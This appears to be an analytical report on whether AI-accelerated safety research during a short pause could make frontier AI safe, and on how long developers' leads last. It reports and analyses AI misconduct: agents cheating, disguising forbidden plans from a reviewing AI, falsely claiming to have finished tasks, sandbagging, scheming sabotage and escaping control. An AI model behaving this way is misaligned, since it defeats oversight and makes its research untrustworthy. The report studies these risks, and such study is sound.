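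How much time this saves depends on how much of the work AI speeds up. Suppose AI does a share p of the work k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one month now takes (1 − p) + p/k months, so research goes 1/((1 − p) + p/k) times as fast. The table applies this formula to a four-month pause, and all its inputs are illustrative.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up (p) | Months of work done in four months, if k = 3 | If k = 10 | If k = 100 |
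|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 80% | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| 95% | 11 | 28 | 67 |

With k = 10, a company gets about 14 months of work from four months if AI speeds up 80 percent of it, but only about 7 if AI speeds up half. In the second case, faster AI hardly helps, because half the work still takes as long as before and four months can never produce more than eight months' worth. The AI 2040 roadmap estimates that safety research would go three times as fast on average, which would turn four months into twelve. With k = 10, that would require AI to speed up about 74 percent of the work.

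OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same limit in the company's own research. As more of the work is automated, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and slow down everything else. In the example with p = 0.8 and k = 10, the work that AI can't speed up grows from 20 percent of a project's time to 71 percent. OpenAI also expects computing power to become a more important limit.

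The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking AI's work. If checking takes a tenth as long as the whole project used to, the 14 months become 10.5. The formula measures work rather than progress, and a year of research on a mistaken idea may achieve very little.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* thought Carlsmith's definition obscured this problem. The commenter argued that a company can't turn chips into research very quickly if people remain a necessary part of the process, and that without them it has more or less handed the research over to AI. Carlsmith answered that people could let the research run and step in only when they saw a problem, but he was willing to treat an alignment MVP as AI that is ready for a handover. That definition makes the speed-up larger but the MVP harder to build within a few months.

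### What AI can already do

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most encouraging experiment so far. In work done largely at Anthropic, AI tried to correct ten known faults in language models. The faults included deception, power seeking, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

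For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open-weight model. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests, and the copies could read each other's results. The rules barred them from using test questions, imitating a stronger model, or making the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

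The best methods reduced all ten faults. The improvement carried over to a test that the copies had never been told about, to models up to 4.7 times as large, and to almost all of the open-ended conversations in which auditors tried to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 safety researchers for seven of the ten faults. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience and had up to eight hours each. The AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting the AI from a human idea made no difference to its results. The AI cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

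But the terms of the comparison favoured the AI. The researchers had to submit their ideas untested, whereas the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine, but they don't claim that it is better than people at this research.

They also ran a test closer to what a company would do during a pause. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the model that Anthropic released. A company could complete nearly fifty such runs, one after another, in a four-month pause. A lack of time is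 therefore unlikely to prevent a company from correcting faults it already knows how to measure.

Other faults may appear only after a model has been working for days. If each attempt takes five days to test, a four-month pause allows only about 24 attempts in a row. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, because capability researchers get their results sooner.

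Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse at research that nobody could reduce to a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave it the central questions of two of other researchers' papers, which were then unpublished. One question, on the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, was close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given unfamiliar data. For each question, the AI had six days, $3,000 of credit to run itself, further credit for chips, and access to the web. The original authors then reviewed its paper as if for a leading conference.

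They rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The AI had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and its early ideas were similar to the authors' own. But it had poor judgement, and gave up on ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. On the personas question, it planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised its drafts, it added caveats and kept the same basic approach. It finished both projects with more than half of its credit unspent.

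The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers also had their own answers to the questions, which may have made them less open to a different approach. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that model failed in nearly all the same ways. Companies have since built more capable models, so the result is better evidence about which parts of research are hard for AI than about what the best AI can do now.

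OpenAI's records suggest that AI still needs a lot of help with more routine work. On 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rate generally rose between January and July, but people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the AI produced.

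In mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday by a person. This figure measures effort, including work that failed, so it doesn't mean that research was going four times as fast. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such measures.

None of these studies measured p, but they suggest that it is high for correcting measurable faults and much lower for research that requires deciding what to study and recognising dead ends. A four-month pause could plausibly yield a year or more of work on known faults, but only six or seven months of work on finding out whether a model's aims are right.

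### Why alignment results are harder to check

Carlsmith distinguishes types of research by how people can tell whether it has succeeded. Some research, including a lot of capabilities research, aims to raise a number such as a benchmark score, and anyone can see whether the number went up. Normal science takes more judgement, but experiments and mathematical proofs help people find mistakes. Conceptual research, which includes philosophy and speculation about the distant future, has no such tests, so people can only think about whether an argument is right, and their record at this is much worse.

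Alignment involves all of these. A benchmark can show whether a training method makes a model lie less, and an experiment can show whether the improvement holds in new situations. But people also have to judge whether either result is good evidence about a future system that knows it is being tested, which is partly a conceptual question.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the experimental part, and hopes that AI could do a huge amount of it and so help people find better ways to check the rest. He also points out that difficulties with checking hold back the automation of other sciences, including capabilities research, so companies have commercial reasons to overcome them. But he worries that the solutions might come only after a company has lost much of the time it needed for alignment.

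A commenter argued that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on alignment. A company can ultimately judge its capabilities research by revenue, and it can try again after a failure. It has to rely on human judgement to evaluate alignment research, and it may not get a second chance if that research fails. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible, and said that restraint on capabilities would be important even if people succeeded in automating alignment research.

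Another commenter pointed out that when an AI says a theory lacks an important idea, a researcher can usually check, but can't easily confirm a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that the same is true when a company asks AI for a better model design, since the company can test the suggested design but can't know whether there was a better one. That reply works better for capabilities than for safety, because a company that misses a better design loses some efficiency, while one that misses a flaw in a safety argument may release a dangerous model.

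*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment without meaning to deceive anyone. Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the mistakes that survive training tend to be those that people miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

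Current models already do some of this, though their mistakes are often easy to catch. When testers gave models impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues expect such mistakes to become harder to spot as AI takes on work that is harder to check.

They also describe how correct results can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model is scheming, and that ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.04 percent. If all ten rely on the same assumption and together provide no more evidence than one study, it falls only to about 18 percent. Copies of one AI have the same weights and training, so their studies are more likely to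 share assumptions, and people may not realise it.

In most sciences, later research exposes earlier mistakes. In alignment, a company might deploy a dangerous model before that happens. A short pause makes this more likely, because reviewers have little time to read the AI-generated research, and there is more of it than human researchers would produce.

### When the AI researcher may have the wrong aims

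A scheming AI could sabotage alignment research. It could also deliberately do mediocre work and withhold its best ideas, which researchers call sandbagging. Careful reviewers might catch the sabotage, but they can't review a discovery that the AI never reported. Sandbagging would therefore make k in the formula lower than it could be, without anyone knowing.

Carlsmith sees three ways to automate alignment research despite the risk of scheming. Scheming may not arise in the models people want to use, researchers may find a way to detect or prevent it, or they may get good research from a scheming AI under supervision. He calls the last option quite scary, because it probably requires very reliable ways of checking the AI's work. So a company needs some progress on alignment before it can safely use AI to make much more.

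Carlsmith expects that AI able to escape human control would also be able to do top-level alignment research. A commenter doubted this, suggesting that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would probably be better at taking power than at alignment. Carlsmith accepted that there might be a stage when AI could escape control but not yet do such research, though it wasn't the case he was mainly considering. If there is such a stage, a company that waits to pause until AI is a first-rate alignment researcher will have waited too long.

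The recent experiments offer some reassurance. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Mostly, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. In a few cases, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of these attempts became the method the researchers reported. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their two projects.

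But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their AI, unlike a scheming model, wasn't trying hard to avoid detection. And the 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that their monitors caught.

The risk increases if each AI helps to check a more capable successor, as in the kind of plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise. Suppose each assessment has a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that five in a row are right is then about 77 percent. A four-month pause might be long enough to do the first assessment carefully, but the later ones could still go wrong.

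### Will the fixes carry over?

When the pause ends, the company will probably give the model more reinforcement learning or train a new one. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If the improvements don't survive, the company will have to repeat some of the work, and by then it may no longer have a lead.

They also found that AI needed several different tests of a fault to produce a lasting improvement. When it tried to improve its score on just one, the improvement didn't generalise. Researchers may not have even one test for a new fault, because some dangerous behaviour may be too rare or mild in today's models for anyone to have measured it.

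This problem is larger for superhuman AI. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than people. Those models are often easy to catch because they state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive, but a more capable model might do neither. A longer pause would give researchers more time to understand why a method works, and so predict whether it will keep working on more capable models, but it wouldn't give them a superhuman model to test.

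The evidence that methods transfer comes from fairly modest steps. In the main experiment, even the larger models were small compared with frontier models. When Sonnet 5 trained the early version of Opus 4.8, the two models were only two points apart on a general AI capability index (156 and 158). These results support using one model to help align a slightly better one, provided the company takes small steps and checks each time. They are poor evidence about a large jump, such as one a company might make after a long pause.

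### How much do people think it would help?

Nobody has measured how much a pause reduces the risk, but several people have estimated the risk itself. Greenblatt estimated it for each of his plans. Eli Lifland, who now works at the AI Futures Project, and a co-author estimated the chances for Magma, Karnofsky's imaginary company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a figure in a September 2026 post, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted.

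| Who | Outcome | Estimate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | AI takes over | 7% under Plan A, rising to 75% under Plan E | About ten years for safety work under Plan A, and almost no dedicated effort under Plan E |
| Lifland | Magma avoids an existential catastrophe | 25% (range 10–50%) | A fairly cautious company with 6 to 24 months to prepare |
| Lifland's co-author | Magma avoids an existential catastrophe | 56% (range 42–78%) | The same |
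| Hubinger | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% | None stated |

Greenblatt's figures are judgements about very different situations. Plan A has more time than Plan E, but also much more cooperation and investment in safety. The difference of 68 percentage points combines the effects of all three, so a company can't expect a few months' delay to produce most of it. But his advice to concentrate on Plans C and D suggests he thinks companies can reduce the risk considerably without much help from governments.

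Lifland and his co-author gave ranges to show how far their estimates might move if they thought about the question full-time for a few months. Lifland believed Magma would eventually have to build AI that could safely be given full control of the future. He thought the most promising ways to do this involved a lot of help from AI, and he gave unforeseen theoretical insights a 10 percent chance.

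His co-author assumed that AI would only have to follow its developers' intentions, and thought there was a 10 to 60 percent chance that it would do so without months of alignment work. If it didn't, the co-author thought Magma had a 50 percent chance of having useful AI assistants, and a 50 to 90 percent chance of correcting the AI with them or 10 percent without them. So the more optimistic estimate depends heavily on alignment being easy or AI being able to help.

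Lifland and his co-author both expected little benefit from doubling the effort on AI risk. To estimate the effect, they imagined losing half of the people working on the problem, weighted by talent. Lifland thought this would lower the chance of success from 25 percent to about 24.3 percent, a relative drop of about 3 percent. His co-author expected a relative drop of 0.4 percent, from 56 percent to about 55.8 percent. Lifland's main reason was that success depends more on how hard alignment turns out to be than on anything people do.

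That isn't direct evidence of what a pause would achieve, because they varied the number of people and not the number of months. But Lifland's reason applies to a pause too. Extra months change the outcome only if alignment is too hard to solve without them and easy enough to solve with them. Suppose a company has a 30 percent chance of needing no extra research, a 15 percent chance of needing up to 14 months' worth, and a 55 percent chance of needing many years' worth. A pause that produces 14 months of research raises the chance of success from 30 to 45 percent. If the 15 percent is spread evenly over the 14 months, a pause that produces only seven months of research raises it to 37.5 percent.

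The AI Futures Project thinks the hard case is the likely one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with companies planning to use AI to speed up safety research. He therefore favours an international slowdown. This is a judgement about the state of alignment research, and it applies a high standard of safety. A company under Plan C would have to accept a larger risk, but might still think a short pause worthwhile if it prevented some of the more likely failures.

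His team has also modelled how long some measures would delay dangerous AI. If developers had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to improve later ones, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. With a 14-day wait, like the one Anthropic is trying out, the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

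In the model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic did in November, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Safety staff still get six weeks to work on the existing model before the run begins, but very little extra time before AI becomes dangerous.

Hubinger was less specific about what would help. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that a solution was not clearly on track. His figure of more than 10 percent is a personal judgement. He was well placed to know about Anthropic's experiments with automated research, published the month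 before, and evidently still didn't think the problem was nearly solved.

That same week, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expressed a similar concern. According to Axios, he wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Neither he nor Hubinger estimated how much a few months would help.

By the end of its pause, a company under Plan C would need an AI it could trust to help find a plan for superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks building such an AI is much easier than finding the full plan. But somebody would still have to decide, within a few months, whether the AI deserved that trust. Bowkis and colleagues think AI can't yet be relied on to make this kind of judgement, so people would have to make it, with little help from the speed-up from AI that was supposed to make a few months enough.

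## How long are the leads of frontier developers?

A company acting alone can spend only as much time on safety work as its lead over the nearest rival allows. Nobody outside the companies can observe that lead directly, but public evidence suggests that the best American developers are usually between three weeks and four months apart, and that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the American ones.

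### Estimating a lead from outside

The simplest way to measure a lead is to compare release dates. If a company releases a model in March and a rival releases an equally capable one in June, the rival was three months behind. To decide whether two models are equally capable, analysts mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

A single benchmark may favour one company's model, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. An analyst can estimate a lead by looking up when the leader first reached its rival's current score, or by converting the current gap in points into months.

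Both methods measure a lag, which is how long ago the leader was at its rival's current level. A lead is the time the rival needs to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the rival moves as fast as the leader did. If the leader took four months to do work that its rival can do in two, perhaps because the rival already knows which methods succeed, then a four-month lag gives the leader a lead of only two months.

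### How quickly American rivals match each other

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

These figures are for individual models, so they include cases where a company overtook itself. For example, in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, OpenAI held first place from 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026 with four successive models. The time other companies took to match each record is a better measure of a company's lead. The table shows this time, calculated from Epoch's scores, for every model that set a record between August 2025 and April 2026.

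| Record-setting model | Released | First model from another company to match it | Weeks taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 18 November | 15 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 18 November | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), 11 December | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), 16 April 2026 | 18 |
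| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic), 28 May | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 9 June | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 9 June | 7 |

The median lead is 14 weeks, or a little over three months. That agrees with Amodei's statement in November 2026 that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

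The individual figures are less reliable than they look. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and scored less than a tenth of a point below GPT-5.2 Pro. Counting that as a match would cut the longest wait in the table from 18 weeks to eight. Epoch AI also revises its scores as it adds results. In an earlier edition of the data, Claude Fable 5 scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, so by those scores Anthropic had not yet matched that model.

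The leader may be much further ahead of other developers than of its closest rival. In August 2026, xAI's best model, Grok 4.6, scored about the same as OpenAI's best model had in February. But this six-month lead over xAI is of little use to OpenAI if Anthropic is seven weeks behind.

### Converting index points into months

Dividing a gap in points by the number of points the frontier gains in a year, then multiplying by twelve, gives the gap in months. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in early September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. At about 15 points a year, that two-point gap is 2 ÷ 15 × 12 = 1.6 months. At Epoch AI's latest estimate of 14 points a year, it is 1.7 months.

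A gap this small is within the index's margin of error. Epoch's 90 percent intervals for the strongest models extend about three points either side of the score, which is equivalent to about two and a half months. The errors in the two companies' scores may partly cancel out, since their models take many of the same tests. Even so, the scores can't show which company was ahead.

They may also have been ahead in different subjects. Lee reports that Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Software engineering probably matters more for automating AI research. Fable 5.1 was ahead overall on 4 September in a competing index from Artificial Analysis (2026).

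The conversion also assumes a steady pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. If progress sped up by that much again, two points would equal less than a month.

The two ways of using the index can give different answers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points, according to Epoch AI. At 15 points a year, eight points would be more than six months. Part of the discrepancy is because scores rise in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151 in April 2026. The first closed model to score at least 151 had come out five months earlier, with a score of 153. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model was 7.5 points ahead, which converts to six months. An estimate in months can therefore easily be off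 by a month or two, even before accounting for models the companies have not released.

### Models that outsiders can't see

Release dates give the right lag only if both companies wait equally long between finishing a model and releasing it. Otherwise, the true lag is the difference between the release dates, plus the leader's waiting time, minus the rival's. Suppose one company finishes a model in February and releases it in June, and its rival finishes an equal model in June and releases it in July. The rival is four months behind (1 + 4 − 1), although it released its model only one month later.

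A company that tests carefully before release will therefore tend to look less far ahead than it is. It could also overestimate its lead, because a rival that appears behind may have a better model that it hasn't released.

Anthropic's Mythos is a likely example. In Epoch's data, OpenAI led throughout the months when Anthropic held Mythos back, yet Amodei believes Anthropic was several months ahead. His claim is self-interested and hard to check, but it may be right.

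ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the same problem makes the American lead over China look shorter than it is, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The article corrects for this by adding two months to the usual estimate, but that figure is a personal judgement.

Companies could publish more about their progress without releasing their models. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that this could help with pacing the frontier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower perplexity means a better pretrained model. If several companies published their models' perplexity on the same text, outsiders could compare even unreleased models. But perplexity wouldn't measure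 what the models gain from reinforcement learning.

### After September 2026

Google's position shows how quickly a public ranking can change. In mid-August 2026, its best score in Epoch's data was 157, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a level OpenAI had passed more than five months earlier. By early November, Google's new Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, had "set the frontier benchmark", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Google may have progressed very fast in the autumn, or it may have been closer to the frontier in August than its released models suggested.

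Gemini 4 Carbon didn't stay in front for long. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon followed within days and each scored 62, according to Qi Ruifeng's *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why are American models ahead again?") (2026).

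The order of the top models depends on the test, as it did in September. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those two models as the top scorers on Epoch's index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and AI research, but finds it poor at software engineering. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 beats Gemini 4 Carbon on a software test, 69.9 to 61.2 percent, but loses on a test of office workflows, 51.4 to 53.9 percent.

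Nobody can reliably convert the three-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index into months, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in late October and the new scale has almost no history. But the releases suggest that three American developers are now close together, at least in what they sell.

### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In November, Amodei estimated that the gap is usually six to twelve months. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so their users can remove the safeguards.

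The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

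On the short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In the long simulation, it got as far as a model from just under seven months earlier. For most of 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the lag has probably shrunk. AISI trusts the long simulations less because it has fewer of them. It also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large improvement in hacking ability it saw in April 2026.

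Later evidence suggests they hadn't done so by the summer. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 security flaws from the Chrome browser and found it far behind the leading American models, The Decoder reported. On Epoch's general index, Kimi K3 was only about four months behind when it came out in July. A model's lag in general ability can therefore understate its lag in a dangerous skill.

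The lag may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months for a more recent pair of models, and says the lag could reach nine months as the United States restricts access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. On the new Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and Fable 5.2 scores 65. Qi notes that the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version of the index and twelfth on the new one, so much of the drop in its ranking is due to the new tests.

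| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Two open-weight models and closed ones, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Amodei | Chinese and American models | Usually 6 to 12 months |
| ChinaTalk | Chinese and American models, including unreleased ones | About 9 months |

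The difference in computing power suggests a longer lag. ChinaTalk quotes an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks Chinese developers close about half of that 13-month gap by copying from American models. Sixteen times is four doublings, so by the same reasoning each doubling adds a little over three months. An American company would need about twice its American rival's computing power to be three months ahead from computing power alone.

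### Would automated AI research lengthen leads?

Leads might get longer near the threshold, because the leader would be using better AI for its research than its rivals. But a growing gap in capability doesn't necessarily give the leader more time.

Suppose the leader is four months ahead when it reaches the point where AI doubles the speed of its research, and the rival's research also doubles in speed when it reaches that point. The table shows progress in months of research at the original speed.

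| Months after the leader crosses | Leader's progress past the threshold | Rival's progress past the threshold | Gap | Months the rival needs if the leader stops now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

The gap doubles, but the rival can always catch up in four months because it will also speed up. After two months, for example, the gap is six months of work at the rival's current pace. The rival does the first two months of that work at its current pace, then doubles its speed and does the remaining four in two months.

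The lead gets longer only if the rival can't speed up as much. If the threshold made the rival's research only 1.5 times as fast, the rival would need 5.3 months to catch up from the third row and 6.7 from the fourth. This could happen if the rival had fewer chips, since automated researchers need computing power both to run and to do experiments, or if the leader kept its best research model to itself. Both seem more likely to hold back Chinese companies than the leader's American rivals.

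Qi suggests that recursive self-improvement may be one reason American companies have pulled ahead of Chinese ones again. The timing fits the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic and largely attributed to AI. But the new tests, tighter chip controls and measures against copying could also explain the wider gap, and nobody seems to have separated their effects.

But evidence from American companies suggests that automating AI research has not yet produced long leads. Anthropic's released models were behind OpenAI's for much of the time it was speeding up, so AI may have helped it catch up. OpenAI also says it has automated part of its research. After months of reported acceleration, three companies released models of similar ability within ten days of one another. If automation had given one of them a long lead, its model should have been clearly better, unless it was keeping its best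 model private.

Epoch's index showed no second acceleration up to the end of August 2026, and the record scores since September 2024 fit a straight line. This doesn't rule out an acceleration in models that weren't public by that August, but it means that most of the available measurements come from before automated research could have had its full effect.

A company that stops at the threshold doesn't benefit from the extra speed of automated research. To get a longer lead, it would have to continue that research for several months, when under the proposal it should be paused. Relying on automation to lengthen the lead would therefore mean taking much of the risk before the pause.

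### Measured leads and the leads the plans assume

| Leader and rival | Measured from released models | Assumed in the plans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American developer over the next one | 3 to 18 weeks, with a median of 14 | 2 to 9 months in Greenblatt's Plan C, 1 to 12 months in the AI 2040 roadmap |
| United States over China | 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7 | At least 1 year in Plan B, 1 to 2 years in Amodei's 2025 essay |

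Measured leads between American companies are at the short end of what Plan C assumes. Four of the seven records in Epoch's data stood for more than two months, but just one stood for more than four, and only if a near-tie is not counted. These periods start on release day, so a company that decides to pause a month after release has a month less of its lead left.

A company with a 14-week lead that wanted to keep the last month of it could pause for about ten weeks. In the illustrative safety budget for a four-month lead, the second audit ends in week 10, so there would be no time for the outside review that follows. Unreleased models might lengthen or shorten the lead by a couple of months. The company would know its own progress but would have to guess at its rivals'.

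The American lead over China is longer, but the average is still well short of the year or more that the national plans assume. Those plans rely on chip restrictions or other government action to lengthen the lead, so recent restrictions may bring it closer to that length. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the lead over China is "nowhere near that long". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none seemed to have a clear answer.

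## Does a lead survive a pause?

A rival can catch up by copying the leader's model, learning its methods or hiring its staff, as well as through its own research. A leader that pauses may also have less money for chips later.

The table shows how long a full stop could last if one of these things happened on its first day. In this illustration, the leader is four months ahead of its nearest American rival and seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer.

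| Event | Months until someone catches up |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| The American rival hires some of the leader's staff, and its research speeds up by 10 percent | 3.6 |
| The American rival learns a method that saves it a month of work | 3 |
| The Chinese developer gains two months by copying from the leader's model | 4, because the American rival is still closer |
| The Chinese developer gains five months by copying from the leader's model | 2 |
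| A foreign state steals the weights and gives them to a developer | 0 |

### Theft of the weights

A pause makes theft of the leader's model weights more damaging. A thief who copies the weights gets the leader's model without doing any of the research. If the leader is still training new models, its next one may put it ahead again. During a pause there is no next model, so the thief overtakes the leader with the first improvement it makes to the stolen one.

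Anyone who stole the model's weights would still need chips to run it and to build a better one. A Chinese developer would have far less computing power than its American rivals, so it might be slow to improve on the stolen model. But it would have the current model, without its safeguards, from the first day.

Two people familiar with security at OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that both companies are at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels, as the Greek news site Newsit reported in *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Companies at that level can repel ordinary attacks but are vulnerable to espionage by the most capable states. Anthropic acknowledged that it needs to invest more in protecting itself against such states.

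Staff are another weak point. Since May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard has excluded sophisticated insiders, and employees compromised by a foreign state, from the threats it covers. Anthropic reasoned that only a few employees could steal a model, and that its main concern at this level was large numbers of people getting around the safeguards to make weapons. That may be reasonable for weapons, but one insider who steals a model is enough to end a lead. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt roughly RAND's fourth security level. Its own plan is less definite, and includes ambitious security research and detailed logs of its AI development.

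A pause is also the best time to reduce the risk of theft, because tighter security disrupts research least then. Suppose the chance of theft is 3 percent a month, or about 11 percent over four months. If security work in the first month cuts the monthly risk to 1 percent for the other three, the total falls to about 6 percent. Starting this work before the pause would lower the risk further, especially if spies would take the announcement of a pause as a sign that the company has something worth stealing.

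### Distillation from a model on sale

A rival can also copy part of a model's ability by using the model. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's answers, often millions of them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but they can also do it with a competitor's model, through fake accounts if necessary.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One of them, MiniMax, was still collecting exchanges when Anthropic released a new model, and it switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

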